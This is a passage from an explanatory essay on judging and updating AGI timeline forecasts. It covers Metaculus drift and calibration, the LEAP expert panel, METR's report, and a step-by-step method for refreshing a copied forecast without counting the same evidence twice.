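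Within five years, the Metaculus forecasts that Toby Ord cited fell from about 50 years until AGI to about 5. A fall that large suggests that the earlier forecasts were mistaken and that the site's users could have corrected them much sooner, but one fall can't prove it.

To see why, suppose the site's users gave AGI by 2030 a 10% chance at the start of that period and later gave it 50%. (Both figures are invented.) If their forecasts are well calibrated, AGI should arrive by 2030 in half of the cases where the probability reaches 50%. The probability can therefore reach 50% in at most 20% of cases, since otherwise AGI would arrive by 2030 more often than the original 10% implied. If the original figure was 5%, the limit is 10% of cases. Such a rise should be unusual, but a well-calibrated forecaster could plausibly see one by chance.

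How the Metaculus date fell would be better evidence of forecasting quality than how far it fell. A few sudden drops after surprising new systems would be compatible with good forecasting, but a long series of small drops would not, because after the first few anyone could have predicted the next one. The forecast also combines answers from volunteers who join and leave, and some may not revisit their answers for months, which could make it lag behind what the most attentive users think. The falling dates in surveys of AI researchers don't provide a separate test, since the researchers and Metaculus users were reacting to the same advances.

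Even someone who suspects a drift shouldn't simply extend it. If the time left until AGI on Metaculus kept falling at its past rate, it would reach zero within about seven months. Individual members of the LEAP panel also show less of a trend than the panel's averages suggest. When LEAP repeated its question on AI's impact after nine months, 15% of those who answered both times had raised their forecast by more than one level on the scale, but 11% had lowered theirs by as much. The forecaster has already made a small correction for the panel's caution and has no good reason to add another.

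Large updates in response to METR's report may also mean that forecasters should have updated earlier. Zvi, who made only minor changes himself, asked people who made large updates what they had expected such a report to contain, given what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own progress. Anyone who would have predicted in October that METR would find a large acceleration should have made most of that update then. But many well-informed people, including staff at METR, had not predicted it. The AI Futures Project had moved its dates both later and earlier within a year, as forecasters should sometimes do when they react to unpredictable news.

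### Refreshing a copied forecast

Most people who have copied a forecast need only check for a new version every three months. The AI Futures Project aims to publish every quarter, though its spring update came out in August. LEAP runs a survey each month but seldom repeats a question, so a new AGI forecast may appear only about once a year. A check also makes sense before any decision that is hard to reverse, such as accepting a place on a five-year doctorate. A source that changes quickly needs more frequent checks. Someone who copied Lifland's August median and waited a year would spend most of that time using a date Lifland had abandoned.

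Between versions, the forecaster can keep a log of the evidence she has used. Each entry needs the date on which the evidence became public and the likelihood ratio she gave it. When a new forecast appears, she should:

1. Check that the milestone and the conditions are the same as before.
2. Convert the new numbers into a full curve, as she did with the old ones.
3. Delete every log entry that was public before the new survey closed.
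4. Apply the remaining entries to the new curve.

Suppose LEAP repeats its AGI question in spring 2027, and the new answers give 28% by 2039. The forecaster had raised her own figure from 20% to 26% by applying a combined likelihood ratio of 1.44 for METR's report and the data on internal work. She should now delete those two entries and use 28%, because the experts could have read about both before they answered. Applying the ratio again would give 36% and could count the same evidence twice. She also shouldn't rescale for the months since 2026 in which AGI didn't arrive, because the experts already knew that it hadn't.

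Switching to another group's forecast after alarming news, instead of waiting, can give the news too much weight. The forecaster's original curve puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 at 1.5%, while the middle of the AI Futures Project's range is 50% for a similar milestone. Moving from one to the other because of METR's report would give that report a likelihood ratio of about 60, when she could justify no more than 3 even for arrival by 2031. She could still have good reasons to switch, such as evidence that the group's predictions have become more accurate than the panel's. In that case she should adopt the group's curve and conditions as published and delete every log entry for evidence that was public before 10 November, when the group published its update, including the entry for METR's report.
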